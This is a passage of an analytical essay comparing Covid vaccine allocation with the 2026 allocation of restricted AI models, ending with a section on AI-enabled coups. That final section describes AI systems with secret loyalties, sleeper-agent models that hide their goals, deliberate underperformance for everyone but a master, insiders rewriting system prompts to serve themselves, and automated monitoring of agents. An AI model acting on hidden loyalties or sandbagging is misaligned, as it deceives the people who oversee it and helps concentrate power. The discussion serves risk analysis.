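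| Equal respect | Equal weight for everyone's interests | Including everyone who meets a criterion |
| Global equity | Access for countries that can't secure vaccine alone | Rich countries help to pay |
| National equity | Attention to groups that suffer most from the pandemic | Priority for people in extreme poverty |
| Reciprocity | Protection for people who take risks for others | Priority for trial volunteers who got a placebo |
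| Legitimacy | Open decisions based on evidence | No tolerance for conflicts of interest |

The framework doesn't rank the priority groups. A nurse on a Covid ward qualifies on three separate grounds, but a government with one dose left has to decide for itself between a retired teacher and a young bus driver. WHO expected national experts to settle such cases using local data.

WHO also anticipated that powerful people would try to jump the queue. It allowed priority for government leaders if the state could not function without them, but only for "a very small number of individuals". Officials had to be able to defend their choices with reasons that even opponents would find reasonable. Publishing the reasons also allowed a group that thought it qualified to argue for its inclusion.

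### Shares by population or by harm prevented

WHO ran COVAX with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. The scheme pooled countries' money to buy vaccines and aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues, 2021) reports 182 participating countries. Richer members paid for their own doses, while donors paid for the doses of 92 low- and middle-income countries.

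The allocation plan, which WHO (2020) also published that September, had three steps:

1. Every country gets enough doses for 3 percent of its population, which in most countries would cover frontline health and care workers.
2. Deliveries continue until every country can vaccinate 20 percent, enough for most older people and others at high risk of dying.
3. If vaccine is still very scarce, countries where the virus is spreading faster or hospitals are weaker get further doses sooner.

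Each government decided who received its doses. WHO chose to allocate doses in proportion to population partly because countries would then know in advance how much they would get, and it hoped this would make them more willing to join.

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) thought that allocating vaccine by population confused equal treatment with identical treatment. Two countries of the same size can have very different death rates, and nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population rather than by the number of people who need them. Under their Fair Priority Model, vaccine would go first to countries where each dose prevents the most years of life lost. The next phase would also consider poverty and lost national income, and the last would favour countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

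To calculate years of life lost, the model uses the lowest death rates observed anywhere in the world at each age. A death at 50 therefore counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one, even if people in the poor country usually die younger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries of 10 million people each must share enough vaccine for 1 million people. In the country with the older population, vaccinating 1,000 people prevents four deaths, and each person saved gains 10 years of life. In the younger country, it prevents two deaths, and each person saved gains 40 years.

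| Rule | People vaccinated in the older country | People vaccinated in the younger country | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by population (COVAX) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Most years of life per dose (Fair Priority Model) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Most deaths prevented per dose | 1,000,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The benefit of each extra dose falls once a country has vaccinated the people most at risk, so under the Fair Priority Model the older country would start receiving doses at some point.

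Some ethicists objected to the Fair Priority Model because of the result in the last row, where 2,000 more people die under the model than under a rule that counts every life equally. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the model's preference for preventing early deaths unethically selective. Emanuel and colleagues reply that early deaths are more common in poor countries, and that surveys show wide agreement that an early death is worse than a later one.

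Some modelling also supported COVAX's rule. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* found that dividing 2 billion doses among countries by population was efficient and equitable. *Optimal spatial evaluation of a pro rata vaccine distribution rule for COVID-19* studied the same kind of rule within a country. An allocation designed to minimise economic damage generally did better, but the simple rule performed better when vaccine was plentiful and regions had similar populations.

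Both rules would have produced a far more equal distribution than the one that followed.

### What rich countries bought in advance

Governments began signing contracts with manufacturers before the trials had finished. A study by Anthony So and Joshua Woo found orders for 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers by 15 November 2020 (summarised in HealthDay, 2020). High-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, had reserved 51 percent of these doses, more than six times as many per person as were left for everyone else. CSPI's *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Canada had the most disproportionate orders, with nearly five times as many courses of vaccine as it needed. So and Woo warned that nearly one in four people might have to wait until at least 2022 for a vaccine (Win, 2020).

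Many of these negotiations had started before COVAX existed. In an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, WHO's Mariângela Simão said such deals were in a way a danger to the plan, but that an ideal world without them was "not how it works".

Emanuel and colleagues accepted that a government may put its own citizens first until it has enough vaccine to keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average. It should then release any further doses to countries where they would prevent much more harm. No institution had the power to enforce this limit.

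### How long poor countries waited

*Optimising health and economic impacts of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation strategies* notes that in February 2021 COVAX still expected to cover about 3 percent of the population in 145 countries by the middle of the year, and up to 20 percent by the end. By October COVAX had shipped 311 million doses, less than a sixth of its 2 billion target, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters*.

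Around July 2021, Israel had vaccinated 60 percent of its people and Britain 51 percent, while 64 countries had vaccinated less than 5 percent, according to *Optimizing global COVID-19 vaccine allocation*. *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage* reports that WHO's African region did not have enough vaccine for an effective campaign until early 2022, about a year after vaccines became available.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many people died because countries missed vaccination targets. The researchers simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, then increased vaccination wherever a country had fallen short. Meeting COVAX's 20 percent target would have prevented about 156,900 deaths in the first year. Meeting the 40 percent target that WHO later set for every country would have prevented about 599,300.

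| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths that reaching 40% would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 347,500 |
| Low | 3.6% | 200,000 |

WHO and Gavi helped pay for this study of their own targets, but took no part in the analysis. The simulation adds doses without taking them from anyone. Some countries missed the targets partly because people refused the vaccine.

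In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) simulated moving doses between countries while keeping the world's supply fixed. They estimated that full sharing from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries but risen by 22 percent in high-income countries, unless the high-income countries had kept their restrictions longer. Most of the benefit disappeared if rich countries shared only after offering vaccine to everyone over 40, because by then the virus had spread widely elsewhere.

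All these estimates depend on how many lives the vaccines saved overall. Watson and colleagues put that figure at 19.8 million in the first year. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports a later study's much lower estimate for a longer period. If the later study is closer to the truth, the delay probably also caused far fewer deaths than the models of sharing suggest.

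### Secret vaccinations in Peru and Argentina

Some officials broke their own countries' rules. In February 2021, as Peru was starting to vaccinate its health workers, journalists revealed that former president Martín Vizcarra had secretly received a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm in October 2020, while still in office. Sinopharm had sent about 3,200 extra doses alongside those for its clinical trial in Peru. The government found that 487 people, including officials and their relatives, had received some of the extra doses. The health and foreign ministers resigned, and Congress later banned Vizcarra from public office for ten years.

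The company that supplied the doses was also selling vaccine to the Peruvian government, so officials involved in the purchase had accepted a valuable favour from the seller. WHO's exception for essential leaders could have covered a sitting president but not relatives, and an official who qualified would not have needed to keep the vaccination secret.

In Argentina the same month, the journalist Horacio Verbitsky said on the radio that he had called his old friend Ginés González García, the health minister, and had then been vaccinated at the ministry. President Alberto Fernández asked González García to resign, and the government published a list of 70 people who had received doses outside the normal system.

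These doses were private goods in the sense of selectorate theory, but personal friendship and self-protection explain the cases at least as well as a plan to keep a coalition together. The cases also involved too few doses to affect either country's epidemic. Emanuel and colleagues had foreseen that a ruling elite might hoard doses. They suggested making later deliveries depend on reasonably fair distribution, but only in extreme cases, because withholding vaccine would mostly hurt innocent people.

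### Donations that followed diplomacy

Governments with spare vaccine could give it to COVAX or choose the recipients themselves. China's donations show the clearest link to diplomacy. In mid-2021 Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that nearly all the countries promised Chinese donations were members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 140 countries had joined, including most of the poorer ones. If 80 percent of the countries in need were members, about 80 percent of recipients would have been members even if China had chosen them at random.

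Nicaragua is a better test because its political value to China changed while its need for vaccines did not. On 9 December 2021, Nicaragua broke off relations with Taiwan and recognised Beijing. Three days later, it received the first 200,000 of 1 million doses China promised. Paraguay, which still recognised Taiwan, had said in March that intermediaries offered it Chinese vaccines if it switched recognition to Beijing. China denied making the offer.

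India first donated vaccines in January 2021, to neighbours such as Bhutan and the Maldives, where it competes with China for influence. That spring, as infections surged at home, it halted most vaccine exports, and COVAX lost the output of its main supplier, the Serum Institute of India. Russia mostly sold its Sputnik V vaccine rather than donating it.

The United States sent about three-quarters of its first 25 million donated doses through COVAX in June 2021 and chose the recipients of the rest itself. The White House's list for direct donations included Canada, which had already placed very large advance orders. The choice may have had a health reason, since outbreaks can cross a shared border, but neither COVAX's rule nor the Fair Priority Model would have given Canada high priority. By late October the United States had shipped 200 million of the 1.1 billion doses it had promised.

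COVAX didn't always choose which countries got the doses donated through it. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* reports that many donors specified the recipient countries.

### Why the criteria worked better within countries

A government usually controlled its country's whole vaccine supply and could tell clinics whom to vaccinate. The main criteria were easy to check, since most people can prove their age or show that they work in a hospital. Watson and colleagues write that most countries put high-risk groups first, including health workers and older people. This is evidence that governments adopted similar priorities, though not that every clinic followed them. In Peru and Argentina, the published order made it easy to recognise when people had been vaccinated out of turn, and ministers lost their jobs.

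COVAX controlled only the doses it bought or was given. By December 2021, the group that checked its allocations had approved 730 million doses, while people around the world had received about 8 billion. Even a perfect rule for allocating COVAX's doses could have done little about the other nine-tenths of the supply. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* notes that in the poorest countries, even health workers could not count on getting vaccinated.

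Joining COVAX was voluntary, and members could still buy doses for themselves. Their leaders answered to voters who would have faced more deaths or longer restrictions if their country had shared doses early. Moore and colleagues conclude that sharing according to need benefits everyone, but they also estimate that it would raise mortality in rich countries, which shows why a government might refuse. Written criteria have little effect on allocators that gain by ignoring them and face no penalty for doing so.

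Other problems made the shortage worse. Watson and colleagues mention manufacturers that did not meet their contracts with COVAX and vaccines delivered close to their expiry date. *COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that COVAX could have prevented the hoarding by investing earlier in vaccine development. More money would have moved COVAX up the queue, but rich countries could still have outbid it.

COVAX was nevertheless important to countries with few other suppliers. It provided about two-thirds of the 625 million doses the African region had received by June 2022. By late 2021 it had begun directing its limited supply, where feasible, to countries with low vaccination coverage that probably had no other source. This moved it closer to the principle of need that Emanuel and colleagues had recommended.

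### How vaccines differ from AI access

A vaccine dose protects the person who receives it and seldom harms anyone else. Those who allocate vaccines can therefore judge claims by age, health and exposure, and have no reason to ask whether a recipient is trustworthy. Politically motivated refusals are harder to recognise when allocating access to AI models, because the allocator also has to consider misuse.

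Nobody can take back a vaccine dose after the injection. China could have stopped further deliveries to Nicaragua if relations had worsened, but the people already vaccinated would have kept their protection. A vaccine donor therefore had leverage over recipients only while it still had doses to deliver, unlike the allocator of a hosted AI model, which can withdraw access it has already granted.

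## The AI cases compared: security, commerce or patronage

Researchers could compare the distribution of Covid vaccines with a published order of priority. They can check much less about the AI cases of 2026, because the allocators published few criteria and even fewer names. The table compares four allocations. Most foreign recipients belong in the first column because they received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

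| | Project Glasswing | Verification programmes | Mythos 5 list of 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocator | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | OpenAI and Anthropic; US officials help review Anthropic's top tier | Commerce Department | OpenAI proposed names and the government responded |
| Stated criterion | Critical software; for most June members, an attack could affect over 100 million people | Proof of identity, legitimate security work, secure accounts | "Trusted partners"; no rule for choosing them | "Trusted partners"; no rule for choosing them |
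| Recipients | About 50, then about 200 | OpenAI planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 |
| Transparency | 11 outside members named at launch | Criteria public, members not listed | Names not announced | Names not announced |
| Route of appeal | None published | Reapply, with no guarantee | Apply for an export licence | None published |
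| Access withdrawn? | Mythos 5 upgrade suspended on 12 June | Some individual accounts | No known case, but the list could change "at any time" | No; public release followed in 13 days |
| Given in return | Shared lessons, confidentiality at first, payment after free credits | Personal or company details, usually data retention, payment | Nothing stated for recipients; Anthropic made promises to the government | Feedback on safeguards |

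Glasswing members at first signed confidentiality agreements that limited what they could tell others about the flaws they found. Anthropic relaxed these limits in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer objecting that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

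University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a copy of a WIRED article, reports that OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers for GPT-5.6 and got feedback on it, but couldn't share how the White House was approving them. Their account suggests that officials had real influence over the list, although OpenAI wrote the first draft.

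### What each explanation predicts

An allocator practising security triage would rank applicants by how much damage an attack on them could do and by how well they could repair flaws and keep the model from leaking. It would disregard their business ties to it, so a well-run competitor would get access before a careless investor. It would end someone's access only after a leak, misuse or a new danger.

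A commercial allocator would favour customers, investors and the companies that sell its models. It might also court large firms that were not yet customers. It would be reluctant to cut off anyone who still brought in money, whatever their politics.

Under patronage, the allocator rewards loyalty, offers access to people worth winning over and withdraws access from those who defy it. Defiance has to mean more than breaking a safety rule, since any careful allocator would remove a member that let the model leak.

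### Investors and distributors on the Glasswing list

By February, two months before the launch, five of the eleven launch partners had public financial ties to Anthropic. In its announcement of that month's $30 billion funding round, Anthropic (2026) names JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as sellers of its models. In its 28 May announcement of the next round, Anthropic (2026) also lists $5 billion from Amazon and a deal with Google and Broadcom for computing capacity.

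| Launch partner | Reason to include it for security | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | Sells Claude, supplies chips and data centres; Amazon is an investor |
| Google | Cloud services, browser, phone software | Sells Claude, supplies chips |
| Microsoft | Cloud services, Windows | Investor, sells Claude |
| Nvidia | AI chips and their software | Investor, supplies chips |
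| JPMorganChase | Banking systems | Investor |
| Broadcom | Network hardware | Supplies computing capacity with Google |
| Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Linux Foundation | Devices, networks, security products, open-source software | None in the two announcements |

Some companies in the last row may be customers, since Anthropic said in February that eight of the ten largest US companies used Claude. The Linux Foundation is the clearest example of security triage, because it is a non-profit and Anthropic donated $2.5 million to open-source security through it.

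Investing in Anthropic was not enough to get a company onto the public list. GIC and Coatue led the February round, and funds connected to Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BlackRock also took part, but JPMorganChase was the only financial company among the named partners. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic gave access simply to reward investors, because any of the other firms could be among the more than 40 members it didn't name.

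Direct sales were probably a minor motive too. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, so the $100 million in free credits came to about 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Even if members later spent five times that amount every year, revenue would rise by only about 1 percent. The programme may have been worth more to Anthropic as publicity and as a favour to companies it depended on. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock market listings by late June, according to The New Indian Express, and having large companies lobby to use its model would help Anthropic attract investors.

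The timing of the June expansion is the most suggestive of a commercial motive. Samsung and SK Hynix joined Anthropic's funding round on 28 May, and five days later Anthropic announced the new Glasswing members. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* lists both companies among them. The Tribune's *Samsung, SK Hynix back Anthropic, valuation goes up to $965 Billion* reports that the deal raised expectations that Anthropic would order chips from Samsung.

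But Anthropic had been preparing the expansion for weeks, so the two sets of talks probably overlapped, and one need not have caused the other. Both companies also make hardware used worldwide. Micron, an American memory maker, invested on the same day and in the same role, yet it does not appear in the reported lists. If Micron applied and Anthropic turned it down, the investment did not buy access. If Anthropic quietly admitted it, the commercial explanation is stronger.

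### Payment and approval in the verification programmes

The verification programmes fit security triage better than Glasswing does. OpenAI, which now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, warns applicants that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access. It considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is vague and could favour a large security vendor over a hospital that only wants to protect itself.

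Commerce still affects who can get access, because OpenAI requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan and Anthropic excludes users of its free plan. To test whether commerce also influences approval decisions, an investigator would compare approval rates for large and small customers that submitted similar evidence. Applicants can't make this comparison themselves. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also says Daybreak isn't available in every region.

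OpenAI has also removed people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. A member that loses access soon after criticising the company may therefore have been removed by mistake, and an investigator would have to check whether members that had not criticised it lost access in the same week.

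### Whether the government punished Anthropic

The patronage explanation looks strongest in the government's treatment of Anthropic. The company refused the Pentagon's terms in February, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down two models. The New Indian Express reports that some people thought the administration had singled the company out for political reasons. In August the California court found retaliation, which made this more plausible, but its finding concerned one of the Pentagon's supply-chain labels, not the Commerce Department's export controls.

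The dates fit less well, because the controls came 106 days after Anthropic's refusal but only three days after it released Fable 5. In between, parts of the administration courted the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House described a 17 April meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive" and wanted wider access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that when officials opposed the expansion of Glasswing later that month, they were also considering an executive order to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

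The government was also a customer that needed computing capacity, so self-interest explains the April objection at least as well as politics does. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

In June the immediate cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the report, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If that is true, Anthropic was defiant again, this time over safety. A developer that dismisses a warning is both a greater security risk and a less obedient company, so this episode fits both explanations.

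Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, and RUSI lists it among the developers that stayed quiet and sought their own deals with the national security establishment. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic, they would have had little reason to delay OpenAI's model.

Officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI got a request before its launch and helped choose the first customers, whereas Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties and lost existing customers. A patron would favor a friendly company over a hostile one in this way. But Fable 5 was already on sale when Amazon reported the jailbreak, so officials couldn't handle the problem with a quiet request before release.

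GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on the market, is a closer comparison to Fable 5. It matched Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests, yet officials put no export controls on it. This is some of the best evidence of unequal treatment, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may not have had the results on 12 June. They may also have feared that the jailbreak would unlock abilities in Fable 5 that GPT-5.5 lacked.

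The US government does not appear to have required political loyalty in exchange for ending the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises. Anthropic did not promise, according to this list, to accept the Pentagon's contract terms or drop the lawsuits. It kept fighting the Pentagon in court through the autumn and kept releasing new versions of Mythos.

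Security concerns therefore probably triggered the June restrictions. The earlier quarrel may have made officials quicker to coerce Anthropic, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

The choice of recipients is even harder to judge. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which companies would get Mythos 5, so outsiders couldn't compare the list with political donations or public statements. Officials evidently preferred American institutions for both models. GPT-5.6's first partners were all based in the US, although their overseas employees could use the model and OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week. Nationality is a crude measure of exposure, but a government might favor its own country because of law, duty or votes rather than to reward loyalty.

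### NATO, ENISA and offers to the undecided

Anthropic's reported admission of NATO and ENISA in June looks more like an effort to win over important outsiders. Organisations had lobbied the company for access over the previous two months, and the EU had negotiated with it for weeks. It is not publicly known whether NATO lobbied.

Anthropic's stated criterion for access is that an attack on the recipient's code could be catastrophic. That fits NATO's military networks. It fits ENISA less well, because the agency mainly advises and coordinates, though it could pass what it learned to the EU's 27 member states. Anthropic also had a reason to want the EU's goodwill, since Tech Brew expected Mythos to face strict obligations under the EU's AI Act from August. The AI Office, rather than ENISA, supervises developers under the Act, so a favour to ENISA would have been an indirect way to influence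 enforcement.

Successful lobbying doesn't show that Anthropic was trading favours. An agency with a good case has reason to argue it, and the company may have learned something about European systems from the talks. Showing that lobbying itself secured access would require finding equally exposed bodies that applied without lobbying and were refused. The June directive covered every foreign country, so the EU's loss of access under it was not a punishment for defiance.

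### Why the same list can fit all three explanations

Large technology companies run software that millions of people depend on, spend heavily on AI and employ lobbyists. An allocator would often pick the same companies whether it ranked applicants by security exposure, revenue or political influence.

A developer can also use one motive to draw up a shortlist and another to choose from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 organisations meet a strict security standard and half of them are already the developer's customers. The developer has room for 100 and picks 80 customers and 20 others. Everyone chosen meets the security standard, but customers had a 40 percent chance of selection and non-customers only 10 percent. Someone who sees only the 100 names cannot calculate either figure.

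Even that gap might have an innocent explanation, since existing customers may already have staff who know how to use the developer's models. Allocators can also judge the same security risk differently, as Semafor's report of US concern about one of Anthropic's South Korean partners suggests.

An investigator could separate the explanations with these records:

- every application, including the refused ones, with its date and the reason for the decision;
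- the allocator's estimates of exposure and competence, made before it decided;
- what each applicant was buying from the developer, investing in it or negotiating with it at the time;
- each draft of the lists that officials saw, showing who added or removed a name;
- applicants' political donations and their contacts with the people who decided;
- what recipients found and repaired with the model.

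If investors got access before equally exposed and competent applicants, the likely reason would be commerce. If officials removed companies that had criticised the administration but kept similar ones that had not, that would suggest patronage. The drafts of the GPT-5.6 list would be a good place to start looking for either pattern, because the list had only about 20 names and OpenAI says it received feedback on them.

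### A developer's supporters and a ruler's

A ruler's supporters provide votes, money or force. Anthropic relies on investors for capital, customers for revenue, a few large companies for chips and data centres, and officials for permission to sell. These groups want different things, and the political theories describe some of them poorly.

Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells its models and was among the first users of Mythos Preview. It also gave the warning that led to the June shutdown. A patron might have punished a client for that, but Anthropic later drafted its scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon's help. Breaking with Amazon would have been hard, since Amazon's cloud division is Anthropic's main cloud provider. In selectorate theory, a leader can keep supporters with small rewards because many others could take their place. Few companies could replace Amazon, so this logic applies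 less to it than to a small hospital, whose business Anthropic would barely miss.

Customers can also leave more easily than citizens can. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering their own models to organisations left out of Glasswing, such as European banks. The more such offers there are, the less a developer gains by threatening to cut off a customer. A customer that pays for a model owes the developer no loyalty. The sale becomes patronage if the developer also expects political help, such as public support in a dispute with the government, and would end access without it. Glasswing's published terms include no such condition.

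The theories fit officials better, but the private good officials control is often permission to release a model, which they grant to developers. Anthropic resembles a swing group because the administration both pressured it and tried to bring it back. Unlike a swing voter, it owned something the government badly wanted to use, which gave it some bargaining power.

Government ownership would make it harder to separate security, commercial and patronage motives. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, following the US government's purchase of 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. As a shareholder, the government would profit from a developer's sales while helping to decide who could buy its systems.

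## Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A leader who relies on patronage depends on other people to accept favours and return them. With exclusive access to a powerful enough AI system, a leader might need very few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use such a system to take over a country. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the executives of AI companies, and they think it could happen even in established democracies.

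Their argument is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No such system existed when they published in April 2025, but they cite researchers and company leaders who thought one could plausibly be built within five or ten years.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse, and in the past this has limited what rulers could do. An AI workforce could replace them, and its makers could train it to obey one person.

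This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced most of a company's researchers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the company might sell one of these systems to the military. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought says the deception in current models is basic and easy to discover, and that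 it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing.

The third danger is that a few people gain exclusive access to capabilities that help them seize power. Rival groups could keep each other in check if everyone had these capabilities, but a group with much better AI than everyone else may be able to act before others understand what is happening. Exclusive access could be dangerous even if the government and the army had automated very little of their own work.

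Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. Auditors with weaker models might miss a loyalty that a stronger model had planted. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately perform worse for everyone except its master, which would create exclusive access.

### How access could become exclusive

Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first developer to automate its research might pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge the leading companies into one national project. Forethought cites a US congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI, though such a project would not require a merger.

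Access could narrow inside a company too. As models become more dangerous, employees may lose access to the strongest versions. A chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security. Automation would also replace the researchers who now need the best models for their work.

The events of 2026 support part of this forecast. Developers withheld their strongest hacking capabilities from the public, as Forethought expected. But Chinese developers kept publishing models only months behind the American ones, so the frontier was not confined to one or two companies. There is no public evidence that executives had better models than their own engineers, although outsiders would have trouble finding out.

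Four kinds of capability matter most for a coup. A model alone would rarely be enough, so the last column lists what else the plotters would need.

| Capability | How it could help a small group | What else the group would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Disable or take over automated weapons, or send false messages through military channels | Weapons that work without soldiers, or officers who believe the messages |
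| Weapons design | Build a private force quickly and in secret | Factories, materials and robots |
| Strategy and persuasion | Win elections, find gaps in the law and divide opponents | A political position to start from, and time |
| AI research | Plant secret loyalties and extend a lead over rivals | Chips and control over how a company develops its models |

The plotters would not have to control the whole army. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening. Officers often stand aside because they think a coup has already succeeded. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who hacked it could give them that impression all at once.

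### The developer's staff as first recipients

The first people to use a new model are the employees of the company that built it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. They also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Staff may also use systems with fewer restrictions and more access than customers get. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal system might be able to read the company's code, use its computing clusters or change the software that trains its successor. Some employees might be able to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's request. Stix and colleagues point out that such an employee could tell the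 system to always act in the employee's interest. They stress that companies disclose little about internal use, so much of their account describes what could happen rather than known practice.

A company can open a new system to everyone who works there, to selected teams or only to its leaders. A smaller group is less likely to leak the model, but it also includes fewer people who might object to how the leaders use it. People outside the company would have even less chance to notice what was happening. A new data centre is hard to hide, but a company that improves its software on existing chips may give no visible sign of progress.

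Much of this work at Anthropic already happens without a person watching. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given time. Automated monitors checked every action and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human. This may be a sensible way to look for misbehaving software, but it leaves few employees in a position to notice and refuse an improper instruction from management.

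### Whether AI-led research can compound

A head start inside a company could grow if the staff use their best model to build a better one. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples every year. If an AI system tripled that rate, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year:

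*efficiency after t years = starting efficiency × 9^t*

Since 9 to the power of one half is 3, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months.

The size of this lead depends on when rivals get a similar system. Suppose two companies start level, and only one has the research system at first. The table extends the example to show the leader's advantage after two years.

| When the rival gets a similar system | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's |
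|---|---|
| After four months | 1.4 times |
| After one year | 3 times |
| Not within the two years | 9 times |

If the rival catches up after four months, the leader's advantage stops growing at 1.4 times, which equals only two months of progress at the new speed. The lead will keep widening only if each new system speeds up research more than the last one did, or if the rival fails to copy the method. Stix and colleagues think each new system could provide a larger speedup, with capabilities jumping every time the company uses a better system in its research.

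In September 2026 Anthropic released data on how far it had automated its own research, which *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way to let the public see inside AI companies. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either leads or does large pieces under close direction.

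That is a very fast change, but it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. A company could hand over many routine tasks and still wait just as long for the few difficult ones. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the figures itself from Slack messages and other work records. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check such measurements.

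The same data are evidence that the process does not yet sustain itself. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use without human involvement.

People also slow the process down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 for writing code and 40 for reviewing and testing it. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so it can go at most two and a half times as fast until someone automates the review too.

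There are also mathematical limits on how fast AI can improve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, studies the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. Some models of runaway progress have a growth curve that becomes vertical at a particular date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time between generations quickly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, for example, there could be no more than four generations a year. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes vertical. Such growth could still give a developer a dangerous lead.

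Some of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, notes that people have defined the term very differently. By August, the use of AI to help build better AI was well under way at Anthropic, which meets one definition, but the company had not reached the stricter one, in which a model builds its successor alone.

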